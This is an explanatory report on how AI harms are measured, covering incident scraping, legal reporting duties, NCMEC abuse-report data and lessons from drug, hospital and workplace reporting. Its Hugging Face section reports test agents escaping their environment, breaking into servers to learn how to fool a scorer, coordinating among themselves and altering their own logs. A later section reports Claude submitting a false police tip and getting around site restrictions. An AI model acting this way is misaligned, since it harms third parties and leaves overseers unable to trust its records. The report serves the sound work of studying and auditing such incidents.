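False positives are a concern here because so few posts qualify. If the model wrongly gave a 5 or more to 0.2% of the irrelevant posts, about 365 of the 895 would be false positives. The researchers found good agreement between the model's scores and those of human experts on 52 posts, but that sample is too small to detect an error rate of 0.2%. Screenshots can also be fake. Links to a chat on the developer's own website are much harder to forge, but they exist only for ordinary chatbot conversations.

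The number of incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. False positives alone probably don't explain this, since the number of posts to be scored grew only 1.7-fold. A more likely explanation is that people used AI agents much more in March than in October. The researchers compared the rise with the growth in posts about AI problems, but they had no measure of how much people used agents, so the rate per task could have risen, stayed flat or fallen.

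The method's main advantage is speed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that incidents can take days, weeks or months to reach the existing databases, while software could find a post within minutes. If a developer announced that a new agent rarely deleted files without permission, outsiders could look for such deletions the same day. A few authentic transcripts would be enough to disprove a claim that the agent never does this, but not to test a claimed rate of one in 10,000 tasks.

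### Legal duties to report

Incident databases depend on someone choosing to disclose an incident, so lawmakers have begun to require reports from developers. The table shows the main reporting requirements as of December 2026.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious damage to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure or widespread breaches, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for systems it supervises | No duty to publish reports |
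| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | AI Office | No duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches, loss of control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority if the danger is immediate | Anonymous annual summary from 2027 |
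| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish reports |
| US rules on medical devices | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Most reports, in a public database |

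**The European Union.** Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets out the reporting duty for high-risk systems. The deadlines in the table come from a summary of the draft guidance by AI CERTs, a certification company. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but it probably has little effect yet because in July the EU postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays those rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 itself was not postponed, but it is unclear which systems it could cover until those rules apply. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

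The European Commission is also late with its guidance on Article 73. It published a draft in September 2025 but had not published the final version as of the summer of 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Even when Article 73 takes full effect, it will not cover many of the cases that surveys and hospitals have found. The act's list of high-risk uses includes exams, credit scores, border control and emergency calls, but not general conversation or companionship. A chatbot whose user becomes delusional after months of talking to it would not normally count as a high-risk system.

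The duty for general-purpose models is more relevant to chatbots. It covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and has applied since August 2025. The Commission published a reporting form that November. Models already on the market when the duty began, including GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply. Mengesha and colleagues add that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

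The California and New York laws are narrower and apply only to a handful of large developers. Under the California law, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A suicide after a conversation with a chatbot would not normally trigger a report. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with an AI-specific reporting duty as of May 2026.

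The FDA's reporting rules for medical devices are much older than the AI laws and apply to devices with or without AI, including software that looks for tumors in scans. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily, so manufacturers are not the only source. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU act also requires reports from organizations that use high-risk systems. But the FDA puts most device reports in a searchable public database, which none of the AI laws requires.

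These reports are still a poor basis for a harm rate. They don't include a count of how often doctors used the device, and a researcher has to match them against the FDA's separate list of AI-enabled devices to find the relevant ones. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumor, the hospital may treat it as the radiologist's mistake and never file a device report. The reporting system mostly doesn't cover general chatbots. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder.

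### What changes when a developer must report

A report that a developer has to file is still the developer's own account, so it is not fully an outside source. The same is true of the federal reports on vehicle crashes.

The threat of penalties makes a legally required incident report more credible than a blog post. Under the amended EU act, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to keep data and explain its systems, and appoint independent experts. It can fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on one that refuses to cooperate. These powers cover AI systems that a company builds on its own models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will also receive the serious-incident reports for those systems. California can seek up to $1 million per violation,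 a small sum for a large developer.

Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for harm. Reporting deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that rarely investigates complaints will have less to report. Suppose one developer investigates 1,000 complaints and reports 20 serious incidents, while another investigates 50 and reports one. The second looks much safer, but both found a serious incident in 2% of the complaints they investigated. Regulators could reduce this problem by also asking companies how many complaints they received and how many they investigated.

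The EU act also lets anyone who suspects a violation complain to the authorities, which creates a record that the developer doesn't control. But outsiders may never see these complaints or the incident reports. In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) listed transparency and public trust among the aims of incident reporting, but the act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and doesn't require them to publish incident reports. Publishing a yearly count for each company and type of harm would reveal few secrets and let researchers compare what a developer tells the public with what it tells a regulator under threat of a fine.

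### Proposals for an adverse-event system

Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), by Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho, recommends that the United States set up a system for collecting structured reports of AI failures, misuse and unexpected behavior. Reports would come from the people and businesses that use AI systems as well as from developers. The authors argue that the most serious risks often emerge only after release, when most of the information is in private hands. They suggest starting small and expanding the system over time, without necessarily creating a new agency.

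An obvious objection is that such a system would receive a flood of reports about harms whose cause nobody could establish. If OpenAI's 0.15% still holds, about 1.35 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week. If one in 1,000 of them, or their relatives, filed a report, an agency would receive about 70,000 a year about this problem alone. Many of these people would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and staff could not tell which ones from a short form. They might spend their time on cases they could not resolve and miss a new and dangerous fault.

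The objection is right about cause, but an agency could investigate a random sample of reports instead of every one. If it examined 700 of the 70,000 reports in depth and concluded that the chatbot had probably contributed to the harm in 70 of them, it could estimate that this was true of roughly 5,500 to 8,600 of all the reports. Software could search the rest for sudden clusters, such as many reports about one product in the week after an update. Regulators already work with uncertain reports about medicines. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects that officials can't always confirm.

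Better evidence would also make more investigations conclusive. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep activity logs and information about the system and its tools, and give them to investigators on request. For a chatbot, the form could ask for the date, the product and a link to the conversation. An investigator could then read what the chatbot wrote instead of relying on the user's memory.

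The total number of reports would still not be a harm rate, for the same reasons that a count of complaints is not. Mengesha and colleagues also argue that incident reports are the wrong tool for harms that are very common or too private for people to report, and recommend surveys and company data for those. An adverse-event system would be best at catching severe harms that users or their families can recognize, such as an AI agent emptying a bank account or a chatbot telling a patient to stop taking medication.

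## Abuse reports and the records of affected third parties

Many people harmed by AI never used it, like the girls in Almendralejo whose classmates made fake nude images of them. In such cases, whoever receives the AI system's output often has the evidence, such as a hotline that gets an abusive image, a platform that removes it, or a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into. These organizations usually know what they received and when, but often can't tell which AI system it came from.

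### How a report reaches the US clearinghouse

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and, since 2024, online enticement and child sex trafficking when they become aware of them. The law doesn't require companies to look for any of these.

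A report often starts when a company's software computes a file's *hash*, a short code that identifies the file, and finds it on a list of known abuse images. New images are not on any list, so companies need classifiers or user complaints to find them. The company sends NCMEC the file and what it knows about the user. NCMEC's staff and software then label the file, try to work out where the offense happened, and make the report available to the police there.

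NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than 99% of them from companies. Over 2,000 companies are registered to report, but only about 300 sent any reports, and five of those sent more than three-quarters of the total. NCMEC is independent of AI developers, but its data depend mostly on what a few companies detect.

The data are published with a moderate lag. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave the 2025 totals on March 31, 2026, three to 15 months after the reports came in.

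NCMEC classifies a report as a "referral" if it contains enough information for the police to act on. It classifies a report as "informational" if the report contains too little, or if the image is viral and companies have already reported it many times. The 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports add up to 2 million more than the total number of reports, so some evidently count twice or date from an earlier year. Referrals probably made up between 79% and 88% of reports.

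### Most of the AI reports came from Amazon

Reports involving generative AI were much less usable. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 1.5 million such reports in 2025 and sorts most of them into the groups below.

| AI-related reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM in AI training data, from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in training data, from other companies | more than 12,000 |
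| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate CSAM | more than 30,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | more than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | more than 133,000 |

Amazon's reports contained nothing that could help the police find an offender or a victim. Without them, about 400,000 reports remain, and about 70,000 of those appear in none of the groups. For a third of the 400,000, NCMEC could not tell how anyone had used AI.

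The total number of reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The last increase is 22-fold, or sixfold without Amazon's reports. Amazon looks by far the worst here because it searched its training data for abuse images and reported what it found. Every developer should do this, since a model trained on such images may become better at producing them.

Other AI companies also sent reports of little use. NCMEC lists companies for which more than half of the reports lacked enough information to show where the offense happened. Besides Amazon AI Services, the list includes Character Technologies, which runs Character.ai; xAI, the developer of Grok; and Invoke AI, which makes image software. In early 2026 NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI.

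One of NCMEC's results tests how well companies recognize AI-generated material. Since October 2023, the reporting form has let companies mark a file as AI-generated. From 2023 to 2025, they marked just over 11,000 files, while NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 as AI-generated, so companies marked at most about 7% as many as NCMEC did. Some companies may have recognized more files but not filled in the field. NCMEC's staff could also have misclassified some files, but hardly enough to explain a 14-fold gap.

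NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. This count is NCMEC's only AI figure that measures harmed children rather than files or reports, and it is much smaller than the others. It is a minimum, because most images never lead to an identified child.

### What OpenAI's 75,000 reports measure

OpenAI sent NCMEC more than 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, a sharp increase on a year earlier. The company says it reports both uploads and requests, according to the article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, so its count includes reports about people who uploaded an abuse image to ChatGPT and people whose request ChatGPT refused. OpenAI would file reports even if its model never produced such an image, so the number mainly measures attempted misuse that OpenAI noticed.

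If OpenAI sent as many reports in the second half of the year as in the first, its total would be about 150,000, more than a third of NCMEC's AI-related reports excluding Amazon's. This comparison is rough because NCMEC may not classify every report from OpenAI as AI-related, and the release of OpenAI's video app Sora in September could have raised its second-half number. NCMEC also publishes a count for each company, which anyone can use to check that OpenAI sent as many reports as it claims. The two counts should agree because they cover the same submissions, so neither shows how many cases OpenAI missed.

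As with complaints, reports can rise while misuse falls. Suppose 100,000 people upload abuse images to a chatbot in one year, and the developer detects 20% of them and files 20,000 reports. If 80,000 people do so the next year but a better classifier detects 60% of them, the developer will file 48,000 reports.

Changes in the rules have similar effects. Reports of child sex trafficking rose 323% in 2025, which NCMEC attributes largely to the new legal duty to report it. Total reports had fallen from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC began letting companies bundle reports of viral content, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. NCMEC warned that the drop did not mean less harm.

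Outsiders can't interpret the developer's count without knowing what share of cases it detects. They can't easily measure that share themselves, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. NCMEC could help by publishing how often another source, such as a victim or a social media company, tells it about an AI user the developer had not reported.

### Hotlines that search the web

Some hotlines, such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, search the web for abuse material as well as taking reports. Their analysts can find images on forums whose owners report nothing, including images made with AI models that offenders run on their own computers.

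HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge* reports that the foundation recorded a 26,385% increase in AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. A percentage this large means the starting number was very small. A rise from 13 videos to 3,443, for example, would produce it. The rise is still alarming, but the number of videos is more informative than the percentage.

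The number analysts find also depends on how many hours they search and where. If a hotline doubled its staff or gained access to a large new forum, its count would jump. Searching the same sites in the same way every month would give a much more reliable trend. It still wouldn't identify the model, because a video on a forum is rarely labeled with the software that made it.

### Takedown records and EU filings

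Platforms remove far more AI-generated content, including fake advertisements and political deepfakes, than child-protection hotlines handle. The platforms' records are large but contain little about where the content came from.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, all but the smallest platforms must explain each decision to remove or restrict a post. They send these "statements of reasons" to a public database run by the European Commission. The form covers the rule the post broke, the relevant dates and whether software detected it. Platforms can mark the content as synthetic media, so a researcher can count the removals with that label, but the form has no field for the AI model that generated the content.

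Even the synthetic label probably misses a lot of AI-generated content. A fake investment advertisement breaks the rules whether a person or a model made it, so the moderator doesn't need to find out which. NCMEC's results suggest that companies often leave this kind of field blank even for the most serious material.

A platform would usually struggle to identify the model that made an image. Some developers attach hidden marks or data to their models' images, but a screenshot or an editing app can remove many of these. People who run a model on their own computers can often turn the marking off. A platform with its own image generator can compare a post with the generator's logs, but that platform is also the developer, so its records are not an outside source.

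NCMEC's takedown records have the same gap. In 2025 it sent companies more than 172,000 notices about abusive or exploitative content, and images and videos came down after 2.6 days on average. Its Take It Down service, which helps people remove explicit images of themselves as minors, received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 files. The service accepts both real and AI-generated images but doesn't separate them in its totals. It shares hashes with platforms, which can use them to identify copies of a file but not its origin.

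### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents that act on other people's systems leave a different kind of record. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and knew that an AI agent was responsible, but didn't know whose agent it was.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's staff concluded that an autonomous agent had run the whole attack, which they reconstructed with another AI model in hours instead of days. They reported the attack to law enforcement and suggested, reasonably but wrongly, that the agent might be using either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download.

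OpenAI had the agents' own records but didn't realize what they contained. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates from OpenAI's technical report:

- July 8 to 13: the main part of the attack
- July 16: Hugging Face discloses the break-in
- July 17: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected
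- July 19: an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert
- July 20: OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible
- July 21: OpenAI announces this publicly

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That may be accurate, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

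Each company could see only part of what had happened, and their first accounts differed materially on how the agents got in, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out. Hugging Face's log could show what the agents did on its servers but not what they were trying to achieve. To find that out, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, read about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's request. OpenAI had said the agents wanted the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

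The agents also made a large effort to alter the logs of their own actions, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a developer's records. An affected company's log is valuable partly because it is on different computers, so an agent would have to change both logs to hide what it did. But Hugging Face's log also included decoy activity, which staff had to separate from real damage.

The investigation also revealed cases that other companies may not have noticed. OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed passwords or similar credentials to access four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners. A third party's records can also be misleading. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to clarify that the agents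 had not compromised the infrastructure of another company, Modal Labs. The agents had got in through software that a Modal customer had left unprotected.

OpenAI was running these models in an internal test, without the safeguards of its public products. The break-in is therefore weak evidence of how often OpenAI's public agents cause harm, and a harm rate for those products would not include it.

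### A false murder tip and other actions on real websites

In Philadelphia, the affected party had a record but didn't know anything unusual had happened. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, claiming it might have information about a case, and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

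The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them, 81 days after the tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The spam label probably prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also gave people no reason to ask who had sent the tip. Even a careful reader might not have suspected an AI, because people who send tips about a murder often prefer to stay anonymous. A researcher who counted spam on the site would have counted this tip without learning anything about AI.

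Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this kind of behavior two days later. It describes four categories:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access code
- getting around limits on a tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages

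Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic notified each agency and called the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic didn't name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As a result, outsiders can't compare its account with the organizations' own logs. The Philadelphia case is easier to check because the police confirmed it and described what they found.

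An earlier investigation shows that a developer can easily miss an incident. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth case, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company found this case about seven months after it happened, and only because it was preparing data for an outside reviewer.

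Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like when it designed the scan.

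The table compares three of these cases.

| | Hugging Face | Philadelphia tip | January incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record outside the developer | Server log of more than 17,000 events | Tip marked as spam | Not public |
| Who recognized an AI agent | Hugging Face, by July 16 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who identified the developer | OpenAI, on July 20 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Time until the developer was identified | 12 days after the main attack began | At most 81 days | About seven months |

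In all three cases, only the developer could connect the event to its model. If OpenAI or Anthropic had not investigated, or had not disclosed what they found, the affected organizations might never have learned who was responsible. Developers' disclosures therefore can't show how many similar cases remain unidentified in other people's logs.

### What agent identifiers and shared logs would change

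One remedy is an *agent identifier*, a code that an AI agent sends with every request to a website. The developer can add a digital signature so that others can't forge the code. With this system, the tip site's records could have shown on July 18 that the sender was an agent run by Anthropic. The police could have searched for other tips from the same source, and the site could have blocked agents from submitting the form.

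Identifiers would also let websites count visits by AI agents and calculate their own harm rates. Suppose a state agency's site records 50,000 visits in a month from one developer's agents, and staff find ten forms that the agents should not have submitted. That is one per 5,000 visits, a rate that doesn't rely on the developer's detection or user count. It would miss false forms that look genuine, and one site isn't representative of the web. But if hundreds of sites kept such records, researchers could compare products and see whether the rate rose or fell with a new version.

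An identifier would probably not have helped Hugging Face. Agents that use stolen credentials and send their traffic through other people's accounts are unlikely to label themselves, and a criminal would remove the identifier. Identifiers work best for agents that make mistakes while doing ordinary tasks. A request without an identifier may still have come from an agent.

For break-ins, shared logs would be more useful. On July 16, Hugging Face could have sent the major AI developers a list of times and network addresses from the attack, and each could have searched its own records that day. This might have identified OpenAI's agents up to four days sooner. To protect customers' privacy, companies could compare hashes of some details before handing over any raw logs. NCMEC already shares more than 12 million hashes of abuse files with 78 companies. Such an exchange would not have uncovered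 the Philadelphia tip, because the police had no reason to ask about it. Developers would still have to search their own logs and tell the people affected.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents like these systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. They also propose a voluntary, anonymized government database of incidents. Removing developers' names would encourage companies to report, but it would also prevent anyone from using the database to check a particular developer's claims.

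With enough cases, shared logs could also show how well a developer's monitoring catches incidents. Suppose affected organizations independently discovered 40 incidents and traced them to one developer, whose own monitoring had already caught ten of them. The monitoring's recall for incidents that victims notice would be about 25%. That figure would not apply to incidents that victims don't notice, which could be easier or harder for the developer to catch. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed first, but one case is far too few to estimate a rate.

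## How medicine, workplaces, aviation and emissions regulation checked self-reports

Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked its servers, but needed OpenAI's records to learn whose agent it was. Older industries have also had to link one party's account to another's records, some for decades. In the six cases below, the self-reports usually missed a large share of the harm. In the aviation case, the outside source also had serious errors.

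### Drug side effects

Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report a suspected side effect to a drug's manufacturer or to the regulator. Most people who send these *spontaneous reports* do so voluntarily. To estimate how many side effects go unreported, researchers look for side effects systematically in one group of patients, for example by reading the records of everyone on a hospital ward. Then they check how many of those cases reached the regulator.

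*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, combined 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the share ranged from 82% to 98%. This range makes any correction very uncertain. Given 100 reports, someone would estimate about 560 cases at the low end of the range, 1,700 at the median and 5,000 at the high end.

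Doctors often fail to report even serious side effects. In five studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 80% for severe side effects and 95% for side effects in general. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for severe ones. Reporting rates can also vary widely between places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of 674 cases had reached the national reporting program. At one Australian center, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. A researcher who scaled up the Australian reports using the Canadian rate would overestimate the number of cases about 18-fold.

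Trends in the reports can also mislead. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, reports to the European database rose after a legal change took effect in 2012, and the increase seems to have come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions.

In 2007, Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system that would look for side effects instead of waiting for reports. The system, Sentinel, began as a pilot and went into full operation in 2016. It uses records that insurers and health systems keep to pay bills and treat patients. Each organization stores its data on its own computers but in a common format. When the FDA has a question about a drug, it sends every organization the same program, which might count the patients who filled a prescription for the drug and later went to a hospital with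 internal bleeding. The organizations send back totals, so the FDA generally doesn't need to see individual records.

An early test concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA had approved in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. The agency soon received many reports of serious and sometimes fatal bleeding. In 2012 it checked them against data from the Sentinel pilot and found that bleeding in the gut or brain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran. The reports had made dabigatran look like the more dangerous drug, probably because doctors have known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and rarely report it, but take notice when a new drug does.

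That first check did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients, such as age. In 2014 the FDA published adjusted results for more than 134,000 older patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program. Patients on dabigatran had about a third as much bleeding in the brain as those on warfarin, but 28% more major bleeding in the gut. The pilot data had corrected one error but hidden the higher rate of gut bleeding. A newly released chatbot could attract complaints as a new drug does, and comparing its users with those of an older model could also mislead if the comparison did not adjust for differences between them.

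Spontaneous reports are still useful for noticing unexpected side effects. The main change is that the FDA now has another source of data for estimating how often side effects occur.

### Hospital errors

Hospitals ask their staff to report errors and injuries, much as AI developers rely on users and employees to flag problems. The usual check is to read patients' medical records. Reading every page is slow, so the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American nonprofit, developed the Global Trigger Tool in 2003. Reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, scan a record for *triggers*, which are clues such as an abnormal lab result or an antidote. If a patient received a drug that reverses opioids, for instance, a reviewer reads further to see whether the hospital gave an overdose. A physician confirms each case.

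Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three methods on the records of 795 patients. They came from three large American hospitals with well-established safety programs. Staff had reported four harmful events. An automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the trigger tool found 354. The "ten times" in the title refers to the automated search. Compared with staff reports, the trigger tool found almost 90 times as many events, including 14 in which the patient needed life-saving treatment. Staff had reported none of those 14. (The paper's total of 393 events is the sum of the three counts, so an event that two methods found may count twice.)

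Several of the researchers worked for the institute that created the tool, so it is worth looking for other evidence. At one of the hospitals, a separate team reviewed everything known about the same patients. Of the patients that team found had been harmed, the trigger tool identified 94.9% and the hospital's reporting system identified none. The tool flagged no patients whom the team found unharmed. Later research supports the main result. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review in which voluntary reports captured about 4% as many events as trigger-based methods did. It also cites evidence that reviewers agree 83% to 94% of the time.

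Medical records are only partly an outside source, because hospital staff write them. But the next shift relies on them to know what treatment a patient has had, and leaving out an antidote would be dangerous, so the records are much harder to neglect than a separate error report.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has used record reviews to check hospitals nationwide. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* reports that hospitals' incident reports captured only 14% of the harm that reviewers had found among patients discharged in October 2008. In a repeat study of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, reviewers found 299 harmful events, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance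 systems*, hospitals had missed 49% of the events, and for another 16% their answers left unclear whether they had missed the event.

The 86% and 49% miss rates are not directly comparable because the two studies counted different things. The first counted only incident reports. The second also counted events that hospitals found through their own record reviews and patient monitoring, which together flagged most of the events the hospitals captured. Staff may therefore be no more willing to report errors than they were ten years earlier.

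Hospitals missed many events because they defined harm narrowly. For 46% of the missed events, staff did not consider what happened to be harm, and for 18%, recording the event was not standard practice. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* recommends that federal agencies agree on common definitions.

Hospitals left some harm events unreported even when the law required them to report. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examines 94 events that hospitals had captured. State or federal rules required hospitals to report 15 of these, and they reported five. The unreported events included two that had contributed to patients' deaths. In another case, a hospital did not report an intestinal infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it. The inspector general's reviewers found that the infection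 had developed more than three days after admission. Nobody outside the hospital could have corrected this mistake without access to the record.

Record review has given the United States a national harm rate that does not depend on hospitals' willingness to report. The rate barely changed, from 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients in October 2008 to 25% in October 2018. But the results arrive slowly: hospitals answered the inspector general's questions in 2023, and the reports came out in July 2025, almost seven years after the hospital stays. A continuous review of a small sample would be faster. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, describe a 650-bed Swedish hospital that reviewed 20 randomly selected records a month for four years. An auditor with access to a developer's logs could review a small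 random sample of conversations each month.

### Workplace injuries

American employers must keep a log of serious injuries at work. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects the logged injuries from a sample of employers and uses them to calculate national injury rates. A company with few recorded injuries may find it easier to win contracts and avoid inspections, so it has some reason to leave cases out. Workers' compensation, the insurance that pays medical bills and part of lost wages after a work injury, creates a second record. Injured workers have a reason to make sure this record includes their cases.

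In 2008, Leslie Boden and Al Ozonoff published a study that linked individual cases from the federal survey and workers' compensation in six states. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made Using Data from a Large Insurance Provider* reports their finding that the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that kept people off work, and workers' compensation missed more than 180,000. About 69,000 of these were missing from both, so roughly 270,000 appeared only in workers' compensation and 110,000 only in the survey.

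Workers' compensation records were therefore more complete than the employers' figures, but they still missed a great many injuries. In some places they may be no more complete. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occupational Health* cites an estimate that workers' compensation captures about 75% of lost-time injuries in California, which is similar to estimates for the federal survey there.

*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* found an even larger mismatch between two registers. One, which collects employers' reports, held 70,063 injuries, and the other, an insurer's, held 44,075. Together they contained 82,949 different injuries, of which only 37.6% appeared in both. From this overlap, the researchers estimated that another 13,522 injuries were in neither register. Under-reporting was 50% higher among workers in precarious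 jobs than among those in standard employment, so a correction based on the average worker would still undercount injuries in precarious jobs.

The estimates of injuries missing from both systems may well be too low. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, point out that reporting starts with the worker telling management or the compensation program. A worker afraid of losing a job may tell neither, and the injury is then missing from both records for the same reason. A survey of workers can find some of these cases. For *Obscured by administrative data?*, researchers asked nurses and other patient-care staff at two Boston-area hospitals whether they had been injured in the past year and whether they had reported it. The second question separates injuries that workers did not report from those they reported but the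 employer failed to record.

The same thing could happen with chatbots. A user who is ashamed of an emotional attachment to one may hide it from both the developer and a psychiatrist. The developer's and psychiatrists' counts would then match, but both would be too low.

The workplace comparisons led the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces federal workplace safety rules, to begin a program of inspections in 2009 to check whether employers were logging injuries properly. A 2016 rule prohibited employers from discouraging workers from reporting injuries and required many employers to submit the data electronically.

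### Near misses in the air

Official data on dangerous aviation events also rely heavily on people reporting them. The yearly counts in *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, which range from 162 to 758, come from pilots. NASA wanted to measure what such reporting missed. From April 2001 to December 2004, its contractor telephoned randomly selected pilots and asked how often they had experienced each of a long list of events. For most of the survey, the questions covered the previous 60 days. The interviewers also asked how many hours and flights the pilots had flown, which made it possible to calculate event rates.

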